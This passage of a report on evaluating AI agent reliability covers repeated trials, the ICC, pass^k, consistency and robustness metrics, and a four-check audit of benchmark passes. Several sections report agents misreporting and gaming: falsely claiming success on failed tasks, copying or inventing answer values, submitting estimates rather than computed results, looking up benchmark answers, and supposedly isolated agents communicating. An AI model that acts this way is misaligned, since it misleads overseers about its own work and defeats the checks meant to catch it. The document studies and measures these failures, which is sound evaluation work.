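The ICC is 1 if each task always gives the same result, and 0 if all tasks are equally hard for the agent and only luck determines which runs pass. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym has an ICC of about 0.5.

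They calculated the ICC from 64 trials of each question in GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and several steps of reasoning. At the hardest level, GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 answered 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63. They take this as evidence that GPT-5 was more consistent as well as more capable.

Despite its higher ICC, GPT-5 varied more than GPT-4o when repeating the same question, with an average within-question variance of about 0.094 compared with 0.044. GPT-4o failed nearly everything, so its results varied little within or between questions, and its ICC was low because the questions hardly differed in difficulty for it. An agent that passes 95% of the time on every task would have an ICC of 0, although few users would call it unreliable.

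The ICC is a fair measure of consistency when two agents have the same success rate on the same tasks, because τ² + q is then equal for both. In other cases q is easier to interpret. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend publishing the within-question variance alongside the ICC.

Their estimates also depended on the number of trials. GPT-4o's ICC on the hardest questions was 0.43 after two trials of each, 0.34 after eight and 0.30 after 64. Most of this decline occurs because they estimated τ² as the variance of the observed success rates, which includes more chance variation when there are fewer trials. Subtracting q/m from that variance removes the bias.

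### Getting an error bar from few trials

Most teams can't afford 64 trials, or even ten. They can still use Milletarì and Kundu's framework, which treats the data as a hierarchy of trials within tasks and tasks within business settings. The evaluator averages the trials of each task, takes the standard deviation of those averages, and divides it by the square root of the number of tasks. The resulting standard error reflects both differences between tasks and chance. It is valid even with one trial of each task, provided there are enough tasks and they are a fair sample. The evaluator then combines the business settings in the same way, with a second round of averaging.

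Two trials of each task are enough to estimate q. The chance that two trials of a task disagree is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so half the share of tasks on which they disagree estimates q. Estimating the variance task by task is much less noisy than estimating it from the total scores of whole runs, by a factor of about 500 in a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated their standard deviations from run totals, so some of the spread between 0.7 and 1.8 points is probably also due to chance.

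A few trials give much less information about a single task. If an agent passes both of two trials, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, but an agent with a 50% success rate would pass both a quarter of the time. Milletarì and Kundu warn against treating that zero as certainty.

They also give an exact formula for the uncertainty of pass^k. With eight trials of a task and a true success rate of 75%, the estimate of pass^4 has a standard error of 29 points, compared with 15 points for the ordinary success rate. Averaging over 100 such tasks reduces the standard error of pass^4 to about 3 points.

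### When trials are not independent

All of these calculations depend on the trials being independent. If the results of repeated trials of a task have a correlation of r, beyond what the task's difficulty explains, the part of the variance that comes from chance grows to

q(1 + (m − 1)r) / (Nm)

With r at 0.2, ten trials are worth only 3.6 independent ones, and no number of trials can bring this part below qr/N.

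Shared state can also make the average wrong. In Anthropic's tests, the leftover version history made the success rate too high by giving later trials help that a real user's agent would lack, while memory shortages make the rate too low. Evaluators have to check that the trials are separate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with one another.

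The results can reveal some of these problems. If trials are independent, the disagreements between repeated trials predict how much whole runs should vary. If runs vary much more than this, something probably affected many trials at once, such as an overloaded server that slowed every task on one day. This comparison won't catch an agent that copies from its own earlier trials, because copying makes the results look consistent, so an evaluator has to check the transcripts for it.

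Some shared causes are outside the evaluator's control. The software or load at the company hosting a model can change at any time. If one agent ran on Monday and the other on Thursday, such a change could look like a difference between the agents. In their main comparison, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka reduced a similar risk by having every machine run every pairing. Alternating the two agents over the same hours reduces the risk from changes at the hosting company.

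## Fifteen models compared on reliability as well as accuracy

Besides narrowing the error bar on a success rate, repeated trials can show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time, whether it takes the same steps, and how much its costs vary. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured all of this for 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks left after removing faulty ones. They ran each task five times under unchanged conditions, and did further runs with reworded requests, tool faults and changed data formats.

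| Group | Metrics | What they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Runs of the same task with each other |
| Robustness | Tool faults, data formats, reworded requests | Accuracy under changed conditions with ordinary accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The agent's stated confidence with its results |
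| Safety | Compliance, harm | The agent's actions with a list of rules, using an LLM judge |

All twelve metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Their main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over two years of releases, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. In November 2026, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* listed accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent ranked third on reliability.

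### Outcome consistency

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the task's observed pass rate, and average the results over all tasks. Five passes in five trials score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the metric is meant to measure repeatability rather than success.

An agent with a 50% chance on every task might be expected to score 0. With five trials it can't, because five results never split evenly. All five agree in 2 of the 32 equally likely sequences, exactly four agree in 10, and the other 20 split three to two. The expected score is

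(2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32 = 0.2

More generally, measuring a task's consistency with K trials overstates it by 4p(1 − p)/K on average, where p is now the true success rate. The coin-flip agent would have an average consistency score of 0.33 with three trials and 0.05 with twenty, so scores based on different numbers of trials aren't comparable.

The preprint's version of the metric had a worse problem. According to Princeton, a mistake in the variance formula gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, so an agent that passed four trials out of five looked as erratic as one that passed three.

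The corrected consistency score is a poor guide to how often an agent succeeds. On the τ-bench tasks, Princeton's results pages list an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.761 for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and 79.5% and 0.829 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 succeeds almost four times as often, but the two consistency scores are close.

These scores also come from only 26 tasks. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 trials, or three runs of each task. Five runs of each would make 130 trials, and no whole number of successes in 130 rounds to 79.5%. With three runs, GPT-5.5's consistency score corresponds to mixed results on five tasks. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* gives that model a consistency score of 0.795, which corresponds to six mixed tasks, and Claude 3 Haiku's score corresponds to seven. A difference of one task is far too small to rank these models on consistency.

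### Comparing the steps

Rabanser and colleagues compare the mix and the order of the agent's actions between runs. For the mix, they calculate the share of each type of action in every run and measure how far apart two runs are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. For the order, they count the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, and divide by the length of the longer one. They subtract each average distance from 1 to get a score.

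Suppose an agent looks up the customer, then the reservation, and then cancels the booking. In another run, it looks up the reservation before the customer. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so the mix score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of three steps, so the order score is 0.33.

All 15 agents on the tracker score higher on the mix of their actions than on the order. The researchers conclude that agents reliably choose similar actions but vary in when they take them, which they see as a weakness in planning. The direction of the gap is weak evidence for this, and only its size is informative, because the order score can't exceed the mix score. Any difference in the mix also requires edits to the sequence, and the edit distance is always at least as large as the divergence.

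Varied steps are often harmless, as with the two lookups here, and may be useful when an agent is brainstorming or working around an obstacle. They matter more when someone has to audit or undo the agent's work, or when a rule sets their order. Rabanser and colleagues accept that evaluators may want to leave these metrics out. The mix score can also miss important differences, since refunds of $80 and $800 are the same type of action.

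### Changing the conditions

Identical repeats show only how an agent handles one version of a task. An agent could pass every trial when a customer writes "cancel my subscription" but fail when another writes "end my plan". Repeats alone also wouldn't have revealed two faults that Princeton found in its own set-up. A missing software component made the agent fail every GAIA task with an Excel file, and the agent could look up some of the benchmark's answers.

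To test robustness to rewording, the researchers had GPT-4o write five casual versions of each request, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. To test robustness to changes in data format, they renamed fields, for example from "flight_number" to "flightNumber", and changed times such as 14:00 to 2:00 PM. Each robustness score is accuracy under the new conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1.

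On the tracker, the 15 agents average 0.97 for tool faults, 0.95 for data formats and 0.86 for reworded requests. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures well but do worse when a request is reworded. However, their fault test was mild. The test software started a fault on 20% of calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. A fault therefore reached the agent on only about 2% of calls, and in four out of five trials with ten calls the agent would have seen none.

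The ratio can also make a weak agent look robust. Claude 3 Haiku has a robustness of 0.98 on τ-bench, slightly above GPT-5.5's 0.97, but its accuracy was low to begin with.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines repeated trials with rewording and faults to test how agents handle several problems at once. The benchmark covers scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and programs check the final state. Gupta ran 20 tasks at three levels of rewording, with and without faults, using two models and two agent designs. The strongest rewording added irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. The faults included timeouts, rate-limit errors, incomplete responses and renamed fields.

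Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 155 of 160 trials (96.9%) with the original wording and 141 (88.1%) with the strongest rewording. GPT-4o did about as well as Gemini with that rewording. The effect is probably real, though it is based on only 20 tasks and both models are old.

Other conclusions in the paper have less support. Gupta reports that rate-limit errors hurt performance most, but they differed from a mixture of faults by only 2.5 percentage points, or two trials out of 80. The difference between agent designs was also small. A simple design passed 72 of 80 reworded trials, while one that reflects on its mistakes passed 69. Because each set-up was run only twice, the benchmark is more useful as a design for larger tests than as a ranking.

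### Tasks solved always, sometimes or never

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and sorted the tasks by whether an agent solved them in all, some or none of its runs. Agent S3 with GPT-5 solved about 36% of the tasks in all ten runs, about 42% in only some runs and about 22% in none.

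The researchers then changed the conditions, ran each task three times in each condition, and compared the results task by task. They counted the tasks that became solved in all three runs, subtracted those that stopped being solved in all three, and applied McNemar's test to the two counts. A second test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, compares the number of successes on each task, so it can detect an improvement from one success in three runs to two.

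| Change | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | −10 | −20 | −1 |
| Clearer instructions | +48 | +22 | +9 |
| Specific feedback after a failure, with up to five retries | +68 | +34 | +100 |

The figures are net changes in the number of tasks always solved. Changes of 20 or more were statistically significant. Kimi's gain of nine was not significant, but clearer instructions significantly raised its number of successes per task. Counting only always-solved tasks would not have shown this improvement.

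Repeating a task under identical conditions can overstate an agent's reliability. Sonnet solved 61% of the tasks in all three ordinary runs, but only 56% in all three when two of the runs took place in an environment that looked slightly different.

The gains from clearer instructions are harder to interpret. The researchers rewrote the instructions using the program that checks each task, so the agent learned more about what the check would accept. Some of the original failures may have come from reasonable readings of a vague request. That supports the researchers' view that ambiguity makes agents look unreliable, but a real user would have to supply the missing details.

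They also tested whether varied plans cause failures, by extracting a plan from earlier runs and refining it. After two rounds, the number of tasks GPT-5 solved in every run was a net 27 higher than with clear instructions alone. Sonnet's number fell by four, a difference well within chance. Varied plans therefore seem to hurt some agents and make little difference to others.

The largest set of repeated trials comes from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and several universities. In it, 18 models attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. The tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consultancy. As in τ-bench, a language model plays the user and a program checks the final database.

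| Model | pass@1 | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same pass@1, but Astra's count of tasks solved in every trial is more than three times Kimi's. Kimi solved more tasks at least once (476, compared with Astra's 360), so it would suit work where someone can check the results and retry.

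These counts are a better guide than most of the pass^20 figures in the same paper. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, an earlier account of the project, gives GPT-5.4 a pass^20 of 25.25%, or 128 of 507 tasks. The paper gives 30.62% because it raises each task's observed pass rate to the twentieth power, the shortcut that overestimates pass^k. With this method, a task that succeeds in 19 of 20 runs scores 36% instead of zero. Li and colleagues chose it because the group-counting estimate is zero for any task with a failure, which makes weak models hard to tell apart.

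The simulated user may explain part of the variation. Its opening request is fixed, but its later replies vary, and some contain invented details. In 1,000 conversations with each model, LLM judges flagged 53 replies with invented details for GPT-5.4 and nine for Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers checked a sample of flags from all the models and confirmed only about half. If half of GPT-5.4's flags were correct and each of those replies caused a different trial to fail, about 42% of the tasks it would otherwise always solve would have at least one failure in 20 trials. The same calculation gives about 9% for Opus 5.

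The gap between those two models is therefore uncertain, but the simulated user can't explain all such differences. Kimi-K2.6, an earlier model, had only 12 flagged replies and passed 38% of its trials, yet it solved only 16 tasks in every trial.

### Whether reliability is separate from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability against the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. They agree that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from this. The comparison between Astra and Kimi-K3 strongly supports them, since the two would seem interchangeable if judged on accuracy alone.

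Pass^k alone can't separate reliability from accuracy, because it rises both when an agent becomes more consistent and when it solves more tasks. Comparing pass^k is most informative when two agents have similar accuracy on the same tasks, as in this case.

Outcome consistency also depends partly on accuracy. The average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks can't be lower than the same formula applied to the overall success rate. An agent with 95% accuracy must therefore score at least 0.81, while one with 50% accuracy can score 0. The minimum is also high for very inaccurate agents, which may partly explain why Rabanser and colleagues often found smaller models at least as consistent as larger ones.

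Predictability depends on accuracy even more. After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100%. *Calibration* measures whether confidence matches the success rate, so that tasks rated at 80% succeed 80% of the time. *Discrimination* measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, using AUROC. The overall score uses only the *Brier score*, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that is always 100% confident gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy.

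Across the 15 agents on the tracker, overall reliability has a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy, which weakens the claim that the two are separate dimensions. The correlation with accuracy is 0.93 for predictability, 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, overall reliability on τ-bench rose from 0.81 to 0.89, and nearly two thirds of that gain came from predictability.

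The smaller improvement in reliability than in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the two scales differ. The 15 agents already average 0.93 on robustness, so perfect robustness would add only about 0.02 to the overall score. A flat line can therefore result either from a test that most agents already pass or from a lack of progress.

The individual metrics support a narrower version of the finding. GPT-5.5 passed 15 more of the 78 τ-bench trials than GPT-5.2, but the number of mixed tasks fell only from six to five. Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, so their confidence matches their overall success rate more closely. On GAIA, though, discrimination has stagnated or worsened, so their confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A user who wants to check only the doubtful answers needs good discrimination.

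### Averaging unlike metrics

An agent that always solves the same one of 26 tasks, always fails the other 25, and correctly states its confidence each time could get a perfect overall reliability score. Claude 3 Haiku is a milder, real example. It fails about four out of five τ-bench tasks, and the LLM judge found a broken rule in 64% of its trials, yet its overall reliability is 0.70.

Rabanser and colleagues would answer that they never meant reliability to replace accuracy, and that they report safety separately. They also say that the equal weights are a default and that users should look at the metrics that matter for their purpose. That advice is sensible, but users who follow it have little use for the average. A steady cost per task can't make up for wrong refunds, and a gain of 0.1 in one metric isn't equivalent to any fixed gain in another.

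Their proposal for deciding when to release an agent works better. They suggest that an organisation require an agent to meet minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves from a trial to real use. Separate minimums prevent a strong result on one metric from hiding a weak one on another. A customer-service company would also need a minimum for accuracy, because an agent can score well on consistency by failing the same tasks every time. Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency of 0.761 comes mostly from such tasks.

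## Checking transcripts, outcomes and repeated trials on the same runs

Most of the studies so far looked for one kind of error, so they don't show how often the same trial would fail several kinds of check. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (October 2026), Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues at the company Centific took one set of passes that a benchmark had already awarded and checked whether the outcome, the transcript and repeated trials supported them.

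Their main test used *Agents' Last Exam*, which Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built from projects that had taken professionals days or weeks. For each task, a program scores the agent's files from 0 to 1. Most of these programs start with "gates", preconditions such as a readable results file, and an agent that fails one gets 0 however good the rest of its work is.

One task asks the agent to simulate plastic flowing into a mould and report the pressures, forces and times. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.476, partly because it submitted some estimates instead of simulation results. The grading program accepts any number within 1% of a hidden reference value, so a lucky estimate would have earned the same credit as a real simulation.

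### The four checks

Sediqin and colleagues ran five agents on 108 of the benchmark's public tasks, all in the same scaffold, and saved the transcripts and files.

The first check uses only the outcome, rerunning the task's own grading program on the saved files and comparing the new verdict with the recorded score. The researchers also used it to look for undeserved failures, in which the agent had the right values but broke a formatting rule that the instructions never mentioned. They found none, because the values were wrong in every candidate case. They couldn't rerun the grading program offline for 11 tasks.

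The second check uses the transcript to trace where a correct answer came from. A program picks out the values in the agent's files that match the hidden reference, then searches for each one in the output of the agent's commands, the files it read and the task's instructions. A value that appears in command output counts as computed. If the agent typed a correct value that has no source, an LLM judge decides whether the task required the agent to compute it. Copying a value from the instructions also counts against the agent if the task required a computation.

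The third check catches false claims of success by comparing the agent's final message with the result of re-running the grader. It uses the re-run result so that errors in the recorded score don't count against the agent. An LLM judge then reviews each apparent false claim, and the trial fails only if a concrete defect, such as a missing file, makes the claim false.

In the fourth check, the agent attempts the task five times under the same conditions. The result is stable if every score falls in the same band (pass, partial or fail). The researchers exclude trials that failed because of infrastructure problems, such as the agent's virtual machine stopping working.

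A recorded pass is trusted only if it clears all four checks. GPT-5.5 is the judge throughout, and a finding against the agent needs at least two of the judge's three votes.

One of GPT-5.6 Sol's passes failed two checks, though an evaluator who only re-ran the grader would have accepted it. The agent scored 1.0 on a task to annotate genetic variants for clinical use. Re-running the grader gave the same result, so the agent's claim of success was consistent with the outcome. However, the pass failed the second check because the task's instructions already contained the credited value, which the agent was supposed to compute. It also failed the fourth check because the five repeats scored 1.0, 1.0, 0.0, 1.0 and 0.0.

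### How many passes survived

The researchers repeated 50 of the 108 tasks with all five agents, which had 84 recorded passes among them. They also applied the checks to public leaderboard runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal. Its tests inspect the final state, and every score is either a pass or a fail.

| Check | Evidence used | Failed on Agents' Last Exam (84 passes) | Failed on Terminal-Bench (180 passes) |
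|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run the grader | Outcome | 34 | 24 |
| Trace the answer values | Transcript | 31 | 19 |
| Compare the closing claim | Transcript and outcome | 7 | 12 |
| Repeat the task | Repeated trials | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four | | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

A pass can fail more than one check, so the columns don't add up to the totals. On Agents' Last Exam, re-running the grader removed the most passes, and value tracing removed almost as many. On Terminal-Bench, instability removed by far the most. Many Terminal-Bench tasks require working code, so there are few answer values to copy or invent.

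The agents lost passes for different reasons. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 12 of its 18 passes to value tracing, while Claude Opus 5 lost only three of its 20 to value tracing and eight to re-grading. The researchers later added three newer agents. One of them, Opus 5.5, rarely gave untraceable answers, but 12 of its 20 passes were unstable. Across all eight agents, 29 of 133 passes (21.8%) survived, almost the same share as before.

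On Terminal-Bench, newer models also misreported their failures less often. GPT-5.6 Sol claimed success in 63% of the trials that failed on re-grading, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 31%. The share was 47% for Opus 5 and 25% for Opus 5.5, but that difference could be due to chance.

Most of the rejections don't depend on an LLM judge's opinion of the agent. Re-grading and repetition alone leave 34 of the 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam and 90 of the 180 on Terminal-Bench. These two checks account for 77% of the rejections on the first benchmark and 87% on the second. A model sorts each grader's gates by importance during re-grading, but this mainly affects the stated reason for a failure. The judge matters most for GPT-5.6 Sol, since value tracing rejected seven of the nine passes that survived the other two checks.

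### How much the checks overlap

On Agents' Last Exam, 34 passes failed re-grading and 20 were unstable, but only four had both problems. About eight would have had both if the problems were unrelated. The gap is larger on Terminal-Bench, where two passes had both problems and about nine would be expected by chance. Repeating a task is therefore a poor way to find passes that would fail re-grading.

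After these two checks, the transcript checks rejected another 15 passes on Agents' Last Exam. Value tracing must have caught nearly all of them, because the closing-claim check mainly catches trials that have already failed re-grading. So about half of the 31 passes that failed value tracing had a confirmed score and stable repeats, and only reading their transcripts revealed that the agent hadn't done the work.

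The closing-claim check adds little when a run is recorded as a pass. It is mainly useful for failed runs, where it distinguishes agents that admit a problem from agents that hide it.

### Why passes fall and failures rise

Recorded passes tended to score lower when the agents repeated the task, and recorded failures tended to score higher. On Agents' Last Exam, passes that changed band fell by an average of 0.12 to 0.31, depending on the agent, while failures that changed band rose by 0.27 to 0.67. Across all tasks, the two effects nearly cancelled out.

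This is regression to the mean, and it happens even if the agent doesn't change. Suppose an agent always solves 20 of 100 tasks, never solves 60 and has an even chance on the other 20. In its first run, it passes about 30 tasks, about ten of them by luck. In a second run, about five of those lucky passes fail and about five of the unlucky failures pass, so the total is still about 30.

An evaluator who repeats only the passes will see the score on them drop from 100% to 83%, and may conclude that the agent got worse. Someone who changes the agent's instructions and re-runs only the 70 failures will see about five new passes, even if the change did nothing. An evaluator can avoid both mistakes by repeating every task.

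A pass that changed band must have at least one lower score among its repeats, so the average for such passes was almost certain to fall, and the fall alone is not evidence of anything in this study. The size of the fall is more informative. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 5.5's unstable passes succeeded in about 2.7 of five runs on average, or just over half the time.

### Problems with the rules

The rules count a score as a failure if the researchers can't verify it. They couldn't re-run the grader for 10 of the 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam. Excluding those 10, 19 of the remaining 74 passes (25.7%) still count.

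The stability rule is also strict. An agent with a 95% chance of solving a task has about a 23% chance of failing at least once in five trials, and about a 64% chance in 20. More repeats would therefore make more passes count as unstable, even though Sediqin and colleagues expect them to give a better estimate. Reporting the success rate for each task would avoid this problem.

In one case the rule is too lenient, because it requires only that the repeats agree with each other. A Gemini 3.6 Flash pass had a recorded score of 1.0 but scored 0 in all five repeats. Because the repeats agree, this pass is among the 19 trusted ones, and it is Gemini's only trusted pass.

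On Agents' Last Exam, 23 recorded passes failed when the researchers ran the same grader on the saved files. When they ran each grader five times on the same files, it gave the same result every time, so something must have differed between the original grading and the re-grading. The original grading may have given credit that the agent hadn't earned, or the saved files may have lacked something that was present in the live environment.

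The Terminal-Bench results make the second explanation more plausible. Sixteen passes failed on re-grading, at least 14 of them on tasks that the agent had passed in every live run. The final state of a terminal includes installed software and running programs, which are harder to save than a results file, though the live grader could also have been wrong each time.

Agreement between the two gradings doesn't prove that a pass is right either, because a faulty grader will repeat its mistakes. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents but hardly changed the ranking. The four-check study used version 4.0, so these particular defects may be gone.

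Value tracing has a different weakness in that it will nearly always miss a number that an agent invents and prints from a program. To test the check, the researchers inserted the correct answer into trials that had passed it. The check caught 36 of 38 cases when the answer had no source, but only 2 of 45 when a script that the agent had run wrote the answer, because the value then looked computed.

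A finding against an agent is much better evidence than a clean result. The researchers read all 63 trials by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol that had failed value tracing, and agreed with every verdict. Across all the tasks they could re-grade, 51% of GPT-5.6 Sol's trials failed the check, compared with 10% of Opus 5's. Differences like this may partly reflect style, because an agent that types its answers directly into a file is easier to catch than one that puts them in a script. Some agents may also have worked out a value in reasoning that the transcript doesn't contain.

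### Small samples and two sets of repeats

Each agent had only 13 to 20 recorded passes among the 50 repeated tasks. Opus 5 kept eight of its 20 passes (95% confidence interval 22% to 61%), and Gemini kept one of its 13 (1% to 33%). These intervals are too wide to rank the agents on Agents' Last Exam. The interval for the pooled rate of 22.6%, from 15% to 33%, is probably too narrow because it treats the 84 passes as independent, although several agents often passed the same task.

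The stability results for Sonnet 4.6 also depend on the set of repeats. In one set, 22 of 87 tasks changed band (25.3%). In another, which used 50 of those 87 tasks, 23 changed band (46.0%). If the 50 tasks had been typical of the 87, about 13 would have changed band. The other four agents ranged from 18% to 28%, so Sonnet looks unusually unstable in the second set but not in the first.

This disagreement probably has little effect on the count of trusted passes. Both sets include all 15 of Sonnet's recorded passes, and five of those 15 changed band in each set. The extra instability was among tasks with partial or failing scores.

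In each set of repeats, nine tasks with partial scores changed band, by the same average of −0.25, although one set had 36 such tasks and the other had 19. Sediqin and colleagues describe the two sets as independent, so the match may be a coincidence. We would also expect it if the smaller set happened to contain nearly all the unstable tasks, in which case 46% overstates Sonnet's instability.

### Reporting a range when evidence is missing

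Instead of counting an unverifiable trial as a failure, a grader can mark it "undetermined". If s of N trials are established successes and u are undetermined, the success rate lies between

s/N and (s + u)/N

When some trials are undetermined, the success rate can be given as a range. The lower figure counts them all as failures, and the upper figure counts them all as successes. Shanshan Gao and Liyi Zhou applied this method to five benchmarks in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* (2026). For each case, they wrote a checklist from the benchmark's own definition of success, then checked whether the saved records supported the success, contradicted it or left it open.

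| Benchmark | Reported score | Range the records support | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 61.0% | 15.9–65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo (malicious text in tools) | 80.7% | 63.7–80.3% | 16.7% |
| τ³-bench retail | 77.0% | 70.7–71.0% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld (imitation apps) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0% |
| MiniWoB (small web tasks) | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0% |

On AndroidWorld, many records lack the phone's final state, so the reported score of 61% could be nearly right or far too high. The τ³-bench retail records have almost no gaps, but the reported score is about six points above the range they support. In 24 cases the benchmark's verdict conflicted with the records, including trials it marked as passed even though a required action had failed.

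Running more trials doesn't by itself narrow such a range, as it would a confidence interval. If another thousand AndroidWorld trials had the same gaps in their records, the range would stay about as wide. Even a range narrowed to a single value would show only that the outcome occurred, not how the agent reached it.

*AGENTEVAL* (2026) describes an evaluation system that Ruiqi Gao of Alibaba Cloud built on the same idea. In some of its test tasks, an agent must ask a document's owner for instructions before it creates anything. In five trials the agent asked and got no reply. The system marks these trials as undetermined, although a check of the final document would mark them as failures. Of 30 completed trials, 23 succeeded, two failed and five were undetermined, which puts the success rate between 76.7% and 93.3%.

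Gao warns against reading that range as limits on a true success rate. The task's rules don't define the right result when no reply comes, so better records couldn't show whether those five trials succeeded. The task's designers would have to decide what the agent should have done.

In a second test, Gao checked the ranges against a known answer. Agents had handled the customer's return correctly in 187 of 192 trials (97.4%) on τ-bench's retail tasks. Gao hid the necessary fields from copies of the records, and an ordinary checker then failed all 192. When Gao hid the order's status in a random half of the trials, the range was 47.9% to 97.9%, which includes the true figure but is very wide.

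Dropping the incomplete records would have given 92 successes in 96, or 95.8%, which is much closer to the true rate. That works only because Gao chose the records at random. In practice, a crash may cause a trial to fail and destroy its log, and dropping such trials would make the agent look better than it is.

The trusted share of passes in the four-check study can also be given as a range. On Agents' Last Exam, up to 19 of the rejected passes could count as undetermined, because the researchers couldn't re-grade them or found no values to trace. The trusted share would then range from 22.6% to at most 45%. If the 23 passes on which the two gradings disagreed also count as undetermined, the upper end rises to at least 50%. The conclusion that most of these passes can't be trusted therefore depends on whether the offline grading was right.
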